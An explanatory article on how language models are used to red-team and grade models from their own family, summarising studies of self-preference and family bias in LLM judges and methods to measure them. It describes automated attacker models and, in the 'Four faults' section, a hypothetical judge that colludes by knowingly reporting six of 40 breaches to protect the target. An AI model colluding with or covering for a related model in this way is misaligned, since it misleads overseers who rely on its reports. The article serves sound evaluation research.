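# Can an AI model be trusted to test and grade its own family?

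## How models came to test their own relatives

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Companies that build these models test them before release by trying to provoke false, offensive or dangerous replies and counting how often they succeed. People used to do most of this work, but developers now use language models for much of it, including writing the test questions, holding the conversations and grading the replies. The tester is often an earlier version of the model under test, another model from the same company, or the same model with different instructions. Anyone who publishes or reads a grade from such a test needs to know how much this relationship may have biased the grade.

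### One test from start to finish

Suppose a public library wants a chatbot on its website. The chatbot can search the catalogue, and the library's rule is that it may tell a reader a printed book is on the shelf only if a search has just shown a copy there. The chatbot is the model under test, called the target. A second model, the attacker, receives the rule and writes messages that might lead the target to break it. In one message, the attacker poses as a reader who is already in the car and wants a plain yes or no about *Middlemarch*. The target breaks the rule by replying that the book is in without first running a search.

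A third model, the judge, then receives the conversation, the log of searches and a rubric, which is the written standard for grading. Its only instruction is to fail any reply that says a printed book is on the shelf unless the log shows a copy there. The judge fails the *Middlemarch* reply. The three models repeat the exercise until they have 200 conversations. The judge fails six of them, and the library reports that its chatbot followed the rule 97% of the time.

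Some tests replace the attacker with an auditor. The auditor either investigates the target over many turns, following up whatever looks odd, or reads records of the target's past work. A judge then grades what the auditor finds. In both kinds of test, the final percentage depends on the target's behaviour, the situations the attacker or auditor happened to create, and what the judge failed to flag.

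*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test at the AI laboratory DeepMind in which Gopher models attacked and graded a chatbot from their own family. (Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults.) The chatbot was built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the attacker was Gopher itself. The attacker wrote half a million questions from a one-line prompt. A small Gopher model, which the team had trained to recognise offensive remarks, then flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's answers, 18,444 in all. The team trained the attacker further, rewarding it for drawing out offensive replies. The most successful version did so more than 40% of the time, but its questions lost most of their variety, and 78% contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would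 do if it were invisible.

### Forms of verdict, and the two ways a judge can err

The Gopher classifier could do only one narrow job. A year later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied general-purpose chatbots as judges of open-ended answers, which no simple program can check. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That result did much to justify using models as judges, but it concerns which of two answers people prefer, not whether an answer is safe.

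Zheng and colleagues describe several ways for a judge to grade answers. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This reveals small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When the team showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 23.8%. To correct for this, they asked twice, once in each order, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

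A judge can instead give a single answer a numerical score. This method scales easily, but the same answer can get different scores from different judge models. With either method, the tester can also give the judge a correct solution to compare against.

Safety tests often produce only a pass or a fail. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document released with the model, describes grading models that check whether each reply is "not_unsafe" under company policy. The published figure is the share of replies that pass. Numerical scores can also be turned into a rate by choosing a cut-off. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one such measurement for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the company reports the share that score 6 or above. A judge that habitually gives a 5 where another gives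 a 6 would lower that share a good deal, even if the model being tested stayed the same.

A judge can err by passing a reply that breaks the rubric (a false pass) or by failing one that follows it (a false alarm). Zheng and colleagues found false passes in elementary mathematics. They showed GPT-4 a pair of answers to each of ten problems, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve problems of this kind on its own, but the wrong answers misled it. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6 of 20, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3.

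False alarms are more likely to be caught than false passes. People tend to look at failures, which are few and interesting, but hardly anyone reads the large number of passes. Perez and colleagues therefore considered false passes worse than false alarms, and suggested lowering the threshold for calling a reply harmful, even though this would leave people with more false alarms to sort out.

A lenient judge can also look accurate. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google's guidance that when most items in a test set are fine, overall agreement with human reviewers is a poor measure of whether a judge catches the bad ones. If six of the library's 200 conversations contain breaches, a judge that passes everything agrees with a careful human reader on 194 of them, or 97%, but catches none of the breaches.

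The problem is worse when the reported violation rate is very low. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs from GPT-5.4 Thinking would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million. If the figure comes straight from a grader's verdicts, false alarms cannot exceed 466 per million, because they are part of that total, but missed violations can. A grader that missed half of all violations would produce the same figure when there were actually twice as many.

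Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology to describe a judge's suspected tendency to favour its own answers. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. However, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the team could not tell whether the bias existed. They added that a controlled experiment would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

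### Degrees of relatedness

"The same family" covers several relationships. In the closest, a model grades its own answers, so the same weights (the parameters set by training) produce both the answers and the grades. In the next closest, one model is used in two roles. Gopher as attacker and Gopher as chatbot differed only in their prompts; in other cases a developer gives a copy some extra training, for instance to make it a stricter judge. A predecessor and its successor are a little less closely related, because the newer model has had new training but usually reuses data and methods from the older one. Other models share a developer and perhaps little else, such as a small, fast model and a large one from different product lines.

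Models from different companies can also be related. A developer may train a model on text that another company's model wrote, and the new model can pick up the older one's habits of wording and format along with the content. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) count this as inheritance in *Preference Leakage*, together with the more obvious case of training an existing model further. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so it is hard to tell whether a judge from another company is independent of the model it grades.

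Li and colleagues tested whether a judge's closeness to a model affects its verdicts. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers, and had GPT-4o and Gemini judge contests between the two "students". For each student, they calculated how far its win rate under its teacher, the model that wrote its training data, exceeded its average win rate under both judges, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of contests under its teacher and 40% under the other judge, its average is 50%, and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score for a pair of students is the mean of their two excess percentages.

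When teacher and judge were the same model, the bias score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when they were different models from one series, and to 2.8% when they came from different series in the same family. In this pairing, then, the bias shrank as the models became less closely related. But with students of GPT-4o and of Meta's LLaMA 3.3, the score was about zero even when teacher and judge were the same model. A relationship is therefore a reason to measure a judge's bias, but does not by itself establish how large the bias is.

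### Why developers use relatives anyway

Developers want a model for the job because human grading is slow and expensive, and no human team could write and read half a million questions for each new version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips in an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI also trains an attack model, GPT-Red, against other models. GPT-Red makes far more attempts than people could by hand, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026).

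None of this requires the tester to be a relative. The reasons for using one are mainly confidentiality, capability and access. Companies hesitate to send an unreleased model, its training records or staff discussions of its faults to a competitor's servers. The strongest model available to a company may be its own, and may not be on sale yet. A developer using its own models also avoids outside providers' request limits and can use versions that customers never get.

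Anthropic's practice reflects most of these motives. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company used the more capable Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7, the new model's predecessor, without safeguards to investigate the new model. It expected the version without safeguards to be especially good at drawing out misuse. Opus 4.7 also summarised several hundred thousand records from the new model's training. Mythos Preview checked a draft of the safety findings against the company's internal Slack messages, which an outside company's model could have done only with access to them.

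Perez and colleagues offered a more interesting argument for testing a model with a related one. They expected a large overlap between the problems a model has and the problems it can find when used as the attacker. In one of their examples, the attacker asked for an organisation's email address, which the target had memorised in training. An unrelated model might never have asked for it. But they also acknowledged that biases from the training data limit both the attacker and the classifier. An attacker from the target's family may be unusually good at finding some faults but hardly ever raise the topics where others occur.

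### Four faults behind one number

If the library's chatbot would break the rule in 40 of 200 conversations (20%) under determined questioning, the report's count of six breaches (3%) would be far too low. Several quite different failures could produce such a report.

The judge may favour its own replies or those of related models. It passes 34 breaches that it would have failed in an unrelated model's reply, because it gives more weight to its own or its family's writing style than to the quality of the work. Researchers call this self-preference when the judge wrote the reply and family preference when a related model did.

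The judge and target may also share a blind spot. In 34 conversations, the target searches for *Middlemarch*, finds an audiobook, and tells the reader that the book is on the shelf. The judge also mistakes the audiobook entry for a printed copy. It would pass the same reply from any model, so this is not favouritism.

The judge makes no mistakes when the probing is weak. The attacker's invented readers are polite and patient, the target breaks the rule only six times, and the judge catches all six. The attacker never asks the questions that would have caused more breaches.

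Collusion is the remaining case. The judge identifies all 40 breaches and knowingly reports six in order to protect the target.

| Fault | Breaches that occurred | Breaches reported | What would help | What would change little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | 40 | 6 | Hiding who wrote the reply; a judge from another family | More conversations of the same kind |
| Shared blind spot | 40 | 6 | Checking replies against the shelf; a judge with different weaknesses | Hiding who wrote the reply |
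| Weak probing | 6 | 6 | A more forceful or differently trained attacker | A better judge |
| Collusion | 40 | 6 | A judge with no reason to protect the target | A clearer rubric |

The library could also plant a few breaches in the transcripts, so that it knows the right verdict in advance. A judge that passes them is grading too generously. The planted breaches alone would not show why, since a biased, mistaken or dishonest judge could pass the same reply, and they would not reveal whether the attacker had tested too gently. If the judge is lenient toward every model, not just its relatives, a stricter rubric is a better first step than switching to a judge from another family.

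Real tests can have several of these faults at once, and misdiagnosing them can make matters worse. If the attacker was too gentle but the library switches to a judge from another company, the new judge will read the same 200 conversations and find the same six breaches. The library may take this agreement as independent confirmation that its chatbot is safe.

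## Measuring whether a judge favours its own answers

A judge that is a good model should often pick its own answers over another model's, because they are often better. Measuring self-preference therefore requires comparing how often the judge picks its own answers with how often careful readers would pick them. Suppose judges A and B each choose their own answer in 70% of pairs. If careful readers would choose A's answers in 75% of pairs and B's in only 55%, then A slightly underrates its own answers and B picks its own 15 percentage points too often.

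Average scores have the same weakness. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then rate their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 rated its own choices 1.09 points above the other models', the largest gap of the ten. But nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's choices among the best, so the gap may partly reflect their quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports the own-answer win rate but relies mainly on a measure that compares how different judges rank the same answer.

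To separate bias from quality, a tester needs independent evidence of how good the answers are. This can come from outside judges, tasks with a known right answer, comparison with another model's equally bad answers, or pairs of answers matched for quality.

### Outside judges as a stand-in for quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three outside models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They called the panel's verdicts gold judgments and treated them as the true quality of the answers. Their measure, the DBG score, is a subtraction:

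DBG score = share of pairs the judge awards to its own answers − share the panel awards to those same answers

Suppose a judge rates each answer by its true quality but adds a bonus, *b*, to its own. It then picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where δ is how much better its own answer really is than the other, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A fair judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). The win rate depends on both δ and *b*, but the difference between the two probabilities is zero whenever *b* is zero.

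The difference still depends on the opponent, because the curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A bonus of 0.5 adds about 12 percentage points when the two answers are equally good (δ = 0), but only about 2 points when the judge's own answer is far better (δ = 3). DBG scores are therefore comparable only between judges that faced similar opponents.

The team drew 500 prompts from each of three collections, covering general requests, German-to-English translation and questions that invite false answers. Judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins. The panel gave it 54.5%, so if anything Qwen had underrated itself. Without the panel, comparing Qwen's figure with the 50.0% that Llama gave it would have suggested a small bias in Qwen's favour.

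Among the models tested, the larger ones had much lower DBG scores. The score was 41.7% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1% for one with 14 billion. For Llama-3.1, it was 21.6% with 8 billion parameters and 0.4% with 70 billion.

How reliable these figures are depends on the panel. The panel and people chose the same winner in 74 of the 100 pairs that both judged. The win rates they gave the stronger model were closer, at 66% and 63%, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. The DBG score uses only overall win rates, which helps, but a score of two or three points is no larger than the gap between the panel and people. The panel may also share the judge's preferences, in which case the subtraction would remove real bias from the score. Chen, Wang and colleagues chose panel members of different types from the judges to avoid this, although one judge was Google's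 Gemma and one panel member was Google's Gemini.

### Tasks with a right answer

A tester can avoid the panel by using questions that have a known answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test (MMLU), and programming tasks whose solutions a computer can run and check (MBPP+). Each of 11 judges compared its own answers with those of seven opponents, which ranged from very small models to GPT-4o. All the judges faced the same opponents, which made the judges easier to compare.

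Some of the judge's votes for itself are deserved. To separate these from the rest, the team looked at contested items, where exactly one of the two answers was right, and calculated two rates:

- The legitimate self-preference ratio starts from the contested items on which the judge picked its own answer. It is the share of them on which that answer was right.
- The harmful self-preference propensity starts from the contested items on which the judge's own answer was wrong. It is the share of them on which the judge picked that answer anyway.

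A judge can have a reassuringly high legitimate ratio and still have a high harmful propensity. Suppose its answer is right on 190 of 200 contested items and wrong on the other 10, and it picks itself on 180 of the 190 and 8 of the 10. Its legitimate ratio is 180 out of 188, or 96%, and its harmful propensity is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

Qwen2.5-72B was the most accurate model on the mathematics problems, and about 97% of its contested votes for itself were correct. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Across the 11 judges, those that solved more of the problems also picked the right answer more often when judging (the correlations were between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tests). They also tended to have a higher harmful propensity, clearly on mathematics and general knowledge and more weakly on programming. *Verification Mirage*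 (2026) found that models checking answers to questions about medical images accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and that on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong.

The 86% may be imprecise because a strong model gets few problems wrong, which leaves so few items that a handful of verdicts can change the result substantially. The figure also averages the rates against seven opponents and weights them equally, however few items each contributes. For Qwen2.5-14B on the same test, the rate was 17% against one opponent and 100% against another.

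Chen, Wei and colleagues also tried having judges reason before giving a verdict. On the mathematics problems, this lowered the harmful propensity of Qwen2.5-32B from 71% to 56%. A version of that model trained to reason at length scored 35%. These reductions in wrong verdicts are useful, but they don't show whether the original verdicts were wrong because of who wrote the answer.

### Another model's equally wrong answer

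A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. It might choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is correct, in which case it would choose another model's wrong answer just as often. Counting all such votes as self-preference therefore mistakes a lack of ability for bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison, which they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They take an item on which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over that reference. Then they replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the reference, and record the probability again. For each item:

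self-preference = probability of voting for its own losing answer − probability of voting for the other model's losing answer

They average this difference over all the items and test whether it is greater than zero.

Suppose a judge has failed 100 hard problems. It then compares its own wrong answer to each problem with a correct one, and picks its own 40 times. When a comparable model's wrong answer replaces its own, it picks the wrong answer 34 times. The judge's harmful propensity is 40%, but it would have made most of those mistakes whoever had written the answer, so only 6 percentage points are self-preference. The other 34 are still a good reason not to use this judge on hard problems, but hiding the author's name would not reduce them.

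Even the 6-point difference may be due to chance, depending on how often the two verdicts on the same problem differ. Say the judge accepts both wrong answers on 22 problems, rejects both on 48, accepts only its own on 18, and accepts only the other model's on 12. If authorship made no difference, each of the 30 split verdicts would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur about 36% of the time. The standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, giving a 95% confidence interval from roughly −5 to +17 points.

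With 400 problems and the same proportions, the split would be 72 to 48. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than 5% of the time, and the interval would run from about 1 to 11 points. The standard error is roughly √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of problems and *d* is the share on which the two verdicts differ. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many problems.

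Strong models rarely supply that many. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment, they had only 20 items for Qwen2.5-72B. The model voted for its own wrong answers on these items with an average probability of 54.1%, and 20.0 percentage points of that remained after the subtraction. This result was statistically significant in their test, but 20 items are weak evidence for a general claim about the model.

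In its reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons, the team attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. This means that, on average, about nine-tenths of the probability that a judge votes for its own losing answer would remain if another model had written that answer. The other 10.4% is linked to authorship. The result does not mean that nine in ten judges are fair, or that nine in ten of the bad verdicts do no harm.

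The results behind the average also vary widely. The average matches the plain mean of the percentage reductions in the paper's 50 results outside news summarisation, and some of those reductions exceed 100% because the judge was harsher on itself than on the other model. Capping them at 100% would lower the mean to about 85%. Bias was absent or negative in 44% of the experiments, and about half the results remained statistically significant. Some of the biases that remained significant are large. On general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 65.4%, and 23.3 points of that remained after the reduction. By contrast, when the team repeated the news-summary experiments of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), GPT-4 was more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for its own.

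The method can miss differences in quality between two answers that lose to the same reference. For example, one may contain a slip in the last line while the other is nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only comparison answers that made the same error as the judge, and then only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The results were broadly similar, though less precise. Leaving out comparison models from the judge's own family also made little difference.

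The subtraction also changed the apparent effect of reasoning before the verdict. Such reasoning reduced the corrected bias of some judges but increased that of others. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B's corrected bias rose from −2.8 points without written reasoning to 18.4 with it. Reasoning can apparently make a judge more accurate overall without making it treat its own mistakes the same as other models'.

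### Pairs of equal quality

Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, and a judge may favour its own answer over another even when neither is wrong. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers of nearly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which was among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

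Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. The team also gave it pairs written entirely by other models, nominated one answer in each pair, and counted how often the judge chose that answer both times. The bias score is the difference between the two rates:

bias = rate of choosing its own answer in both orders − rate of choosing the nominated answer in both orders

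LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the nominated one 43.4%, which gives a bias of +0.307. At the other end of the range, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time, for a bias of −0.229. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had a bias close to zero.

Before interpreting these scores, the team checked whether each model could judge at all. They gave it 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better, and required it to find the better answer in at least 80. Seven of the twenty models failed. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, had the least biased score in the study, −0.001, because it was hardly judging the answers. It found the better answer in only 51 of the 100 pairs, and it chose its own answer in both orders in under 1% of pairs.

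Of the 13 models that passed, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. The paper calls the first six "Machiavellian Judges", which suggests a strategy that a win rate cannot show.

The matching is approximate, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when rating the same answer, about twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. Averaging their scores reduces this noise but does not remove it. Three human experts also grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs. The team had picked most of these pairs to be difficult. The main findings held when the team repeated the analysis with stricter and looser definitions of "equal".

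The baseline also corrects for less than the paper suggests. Each pair of outside answers can appear twice, with a different answer nominated each time, so by definition the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. It therefore corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but not for a judge that favours long answers and also writes them. Such a judge would get a positive score even if it favoured long answers equally, whoever wrote them.

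The team also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge say which answer was better on each of five points (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) instead of giving a single overall verdict. The answer that won most of the points won the comparison, which makes it harder for a familiar style to decide the result. In four strongly biased models, the bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less. Asking only for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse. The five-part version needs only a new prompt, though it costs more to run. It is worth trying on a judge with a known bias, but the tester should measure the bias again afterwards, because a reduction of about a third leaves most of it in place.

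### Are stronger models fairer judges?

*Beyond the Surface* suggests that larger models favour their own answers less, since scores on DBG, its measure of this bias, fell steeply with size. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* suggests the opposite, because stronger models were more likely to stand by their own wrong answers. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias as a judge.

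Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which pairs of answers they count. The DBG score covers every pair, while the harmful propensity covers only those in which the judge's own answer was worse. Suppose a weak judge's answers are better than the opponent's in only 10% of pairs, and it picks winners at random. It picks itself in 50% of pairs, so its DBG score is 40 points and its harmful propensity is 50%. Suppose a strong judge's answers are better in 90% of pairs, and it picks itself in 95% of those and 86% of the rest. It picks itself in about 94% of all pairs, so its DBG score is only 4 points, but its harmful propensity is 86%. The strong judge therefore appears less biased than the weak one by DBG score but more biased by harmful propensity.

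The example also shows how random voting by a weak model can look like strong self-preference. This seems to have happened in *Beyond the Surface*. Roytburg and colleagues used their own baseline to reanalyse the answers and verdicts released with that paper. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 models judging their own answers to general requests against Llama-3.1-70B's, on items where the panel preferred Llama's answer.

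| Size of Qwen2.5 judge (billion parameters) | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Left after subtracting votes for another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

Larger models look less biased than smaller ones before the subtraction, but more biased after it. The smallest judge voted almost at random, regardless of who had written the answer. The larger judges made fewer mistakes overall, but more of those mistakes depended on the answer being their own.

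This trend comes from one series of models and one opponent, so it may not hold for every judge. Yang and colleagues compared models from many developers, so differences in training could easily hide an effect of model size. They also used equally good answers, so their test did not measure whether a capable judge favours its own answer when that answer is wrong. Among the judges that passed their competence check, the bias ranged from strongly for their own answers to strongly against them.

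Whether a judge favours its own answers also depends on the task. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models that can read images write captions and score one another's. After adjusting the scores for how strict each judge was and how good each author was, they found that all 12 still favoured their own captions and some also favoured those of related models. Because the adjustment puts every model on a common scale, the results are better evidence that a judge stands out than of how many points the bias adds. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models would accept a correct fix to their own draft less often than a fresh model would, and found little or no such resistance. A model may therefore favour its own prose when scoring it and still accept a correction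 that a program has checked.

Most of the models in the older experiments are now well behind the best available. Chae and colleagues tested more recent judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. After they adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good from bad, the average bias was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that unadjusted score gaps can mislead. It is weaker evidence that current models would judge their own prose fairly, because the judges were rating lists of ready-made story ingredients, which had no writing style to recognise.

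A stronger judge is still usually the better choice for reducing mistakes overall. But in a safety test of the judge's own model, the model's failures matter most, and a more capable judge won't necessarily grade those fairly.

### Running the measurement

For a test that has right and wrong outcomes, comparing the judge's own failures with another model's is the most informative design. The library from the earlier example could use it to find out whether a judge excuses its own false claims about books on the shelf:

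1. Use the same rubric, instructions and form of verdict as in the real test. A bias in picking between two essays may not carry over to passing or failing one reply.
2. Check that the judge is competent. Give it clear cases written by other models, some good and some bad, and stop if it cannot reliably tell them apart. Yang and colleagues required 80% accuracy where guessing would give 50%.
3. Have the judge model and several others reply to the same readers' questions. Settle which replies break the rule without asking the judge. The library can use its search log, and other testers might run code or ask people.
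4. Keep the questions on which the judge model's own reply broke the rule. Match each with another model's reply that broke it too, if possible in the same way. Remove the names.
5. Collect the judge's verdict on each reply separately. If the real test uses pairs, set each bad reply against the same good one and ask in both orders.
6. Subtract question by question and calculate a confidence interval. If a question appears in several comparisons, resample whole questions when estimating the error, because verdicts on the same question tend to go together.
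7. Report both failure rates, the difference between them and the number of questions. "It passed 40% of its own breaches and 34% of another model's, on 100 questions" is far more useful than "a bias of 6 points".

If no right answers exist, pairs of answers of equal quality or an outside panel can replace steps 3 and 4. The result then depends on the scoring models, so people should check a sample of those models' verdicts, especially the close ones.

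One sign that a measurement has gone wrong is that a judge gives nearly everything the same score. In the study by Chae and colleagues, two of the ten judges put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The ten judges together appeared to favour their own answers by 0.181 points, but almost all of that effect disappeared when those two were excluded.

Self-preference is also hard to measure when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested three commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each reversed its verdict on more than 45% of pairs when the order was swapped. Discarding those pairs leaves mainly the ones the judge found easy, and a bias calculated from these easier pairs may not apply to the rest.

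The tester should also be suspicious if the bias depends on one opponent, disappears when a different comparison model supplies the wrong answers, or was measured on only a few dozen items. A weak judge with a very large bias is probably guessing. If the outside panel comes from the judge's own family, a bias near zero may mean only that the panel and the judge prefer the same answers.

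## Measuring leniency toward a whole family

A judge that passes 90% of its relatives' replies but only 80% of other models' may be favouring its family, or its relatives may behave better. To tell which, a tester needs a crossed design, in which every judge grades every target and both judges and targets come from at least two families.

### Separating strictness, quality and family

With two families, A and B, the design gives four pass rates:

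| | Replies from family A | Replies from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 80% |
| Judge B | 84% | 82% |

Judge A passes family A's replies 10 percentage points more often than family B's. Judge B also passes family A more often, but only by 2 points. The 8-point difference between these gaps is the interaction. It can't come from judge A being lenient in general, which would raise both of its pass rates equally, or from family A behaving better, which would raise family A's pass rate equally with both judges. If the two judges are equally biased, each gives its own family a 4-point bonus.

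A regression does the same calculation for any number of judges and targets:

pass rate of judge *j* for target *t* = μ + α*ⱼ* + β*ₜ* + γ × *S*

- μ is the pass rate for one judge and one target chosen as reference points, before any family bonus.
- α*ⱼ* is how much more lenient judge *j* is than the reference judge, whoever wrote the reply.
- β*ₜ* is how much better target *t* does than the reference target, whoever is judging.
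- *S* is 1 if the judge and target belong to the same family and 0 if they don't.
- γ is the same-family term, the bonus that a judge gives its relatives.

With judge B and family B as the reference points, the values in the example are μ = 78, α = 2 for judge A, β = 6 for family A, and γ = 4. Adding the terms that apply to each judge and family reproduces all four rates. For judge A and family A, the sum is 78 + 2 + 6 + 4 = 90.

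For pass-or-fail verdicts, analysts usually fit a logistic regression. It has the same terms, but they add up to the logarithm of the odds of a pass, so the predicted pass rate can't exceed 100%. In the example, γ is about 0.33 on this scale, so the odds of a pass are about 1.4 times as high when a relative is judging.

The example's 8-point interaction is less certain than it looks. If each of the four rates comes from 200 replies and all the verdicts are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points. With 1,000 replies per rate, the interval runs from about 3.5 to 12.5 points. The true interval is usually a little narrower because both judges read the same replies, so their verdicts aren't independent.

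Even with unlimited data, two families can't show which judge is biased. All three rows below fit the four pass rates exactly.

| Judge A's bonus to family A | Judge B's bonus to family B | Judge A's extra leniency | Family A's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| 8 points | 0 | −2 points | 2 points |
| 0 | 8 points | 6 points | 10 points |

The design also cannot show whether judges are scoring relatives too high or rivals too low, since both produce the same interaction. Testing the judges on replies whose correct verdicts are known would settle both questions.

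A third family also helps, because six of the nine pass rates then involve no relatives. Those six are enough to estimate every judge's leniency and every target's quality, and the other three give a separate bonus for each family. But this method assumes that unrelated judges differ only in overall strictness. A weak judge that can't tell excellent replies from good ones will underrate the best family, and a capable judge from that family that rates it correctly will look biased.

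Finally, the design compares judges only with one another. If every judge passes the same dangerous reply, β rises and the target looks safer than it is, but γ does not change.

### How much judges favour their relatives

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of family preference. It used four families of models whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge scored its own output, so self-preference couldn't be mistaken for family preference. The judges compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and gave 9,312 verdicts. An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the winner changed with the order.

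Every comparison is worth one point in total, so a judge can't be lenient to everyone and the strictness term disappears. Differences in answer quality can still distort the result if bias is measured by comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased (16.0 points) and the Yi judge not at all (−0.4 points), but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families and Yi's were the weakest.

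Awuni and colleagues instead compared the support each family's answers received from its own judge and from the other three judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% and 42.1%, so support from the family's own judge was 7.6 points higher in both cases. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average across the four families was 6.7 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

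If a family's quality is *b* above average and its own judge gives it extra support *g*, the obvious calculation gives 4/3 × (*b* + *g*), which mixes the two. The corrected calculation gives 4/3 × *g*. The factor is 4/3 because the extra support must sum to zero across the four judges, so when one judge's is *g*, the other three average −*g*/3, a difference of 4/3 × *g*.

Differences in answer quality don't seem to explain the family preference. Two human readers who did not know which model wrote which answer agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons. When the team added these verdicts to a regression on the matching data, the same-family coefficient changed only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. The human labels were noisy, though, and could have missed small differences in quality.

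Familiarity may explain much of the preference. A language model gives every piece of text a probability, and relatives' answers were about twice as predictable to the judges, per token (a word or part of a word), as other families' answers. Adding predictability to the regression cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This does not prove that familiarity caused the preference, since something else could both make a relative's text more predictable and raise the judge's preference for it.

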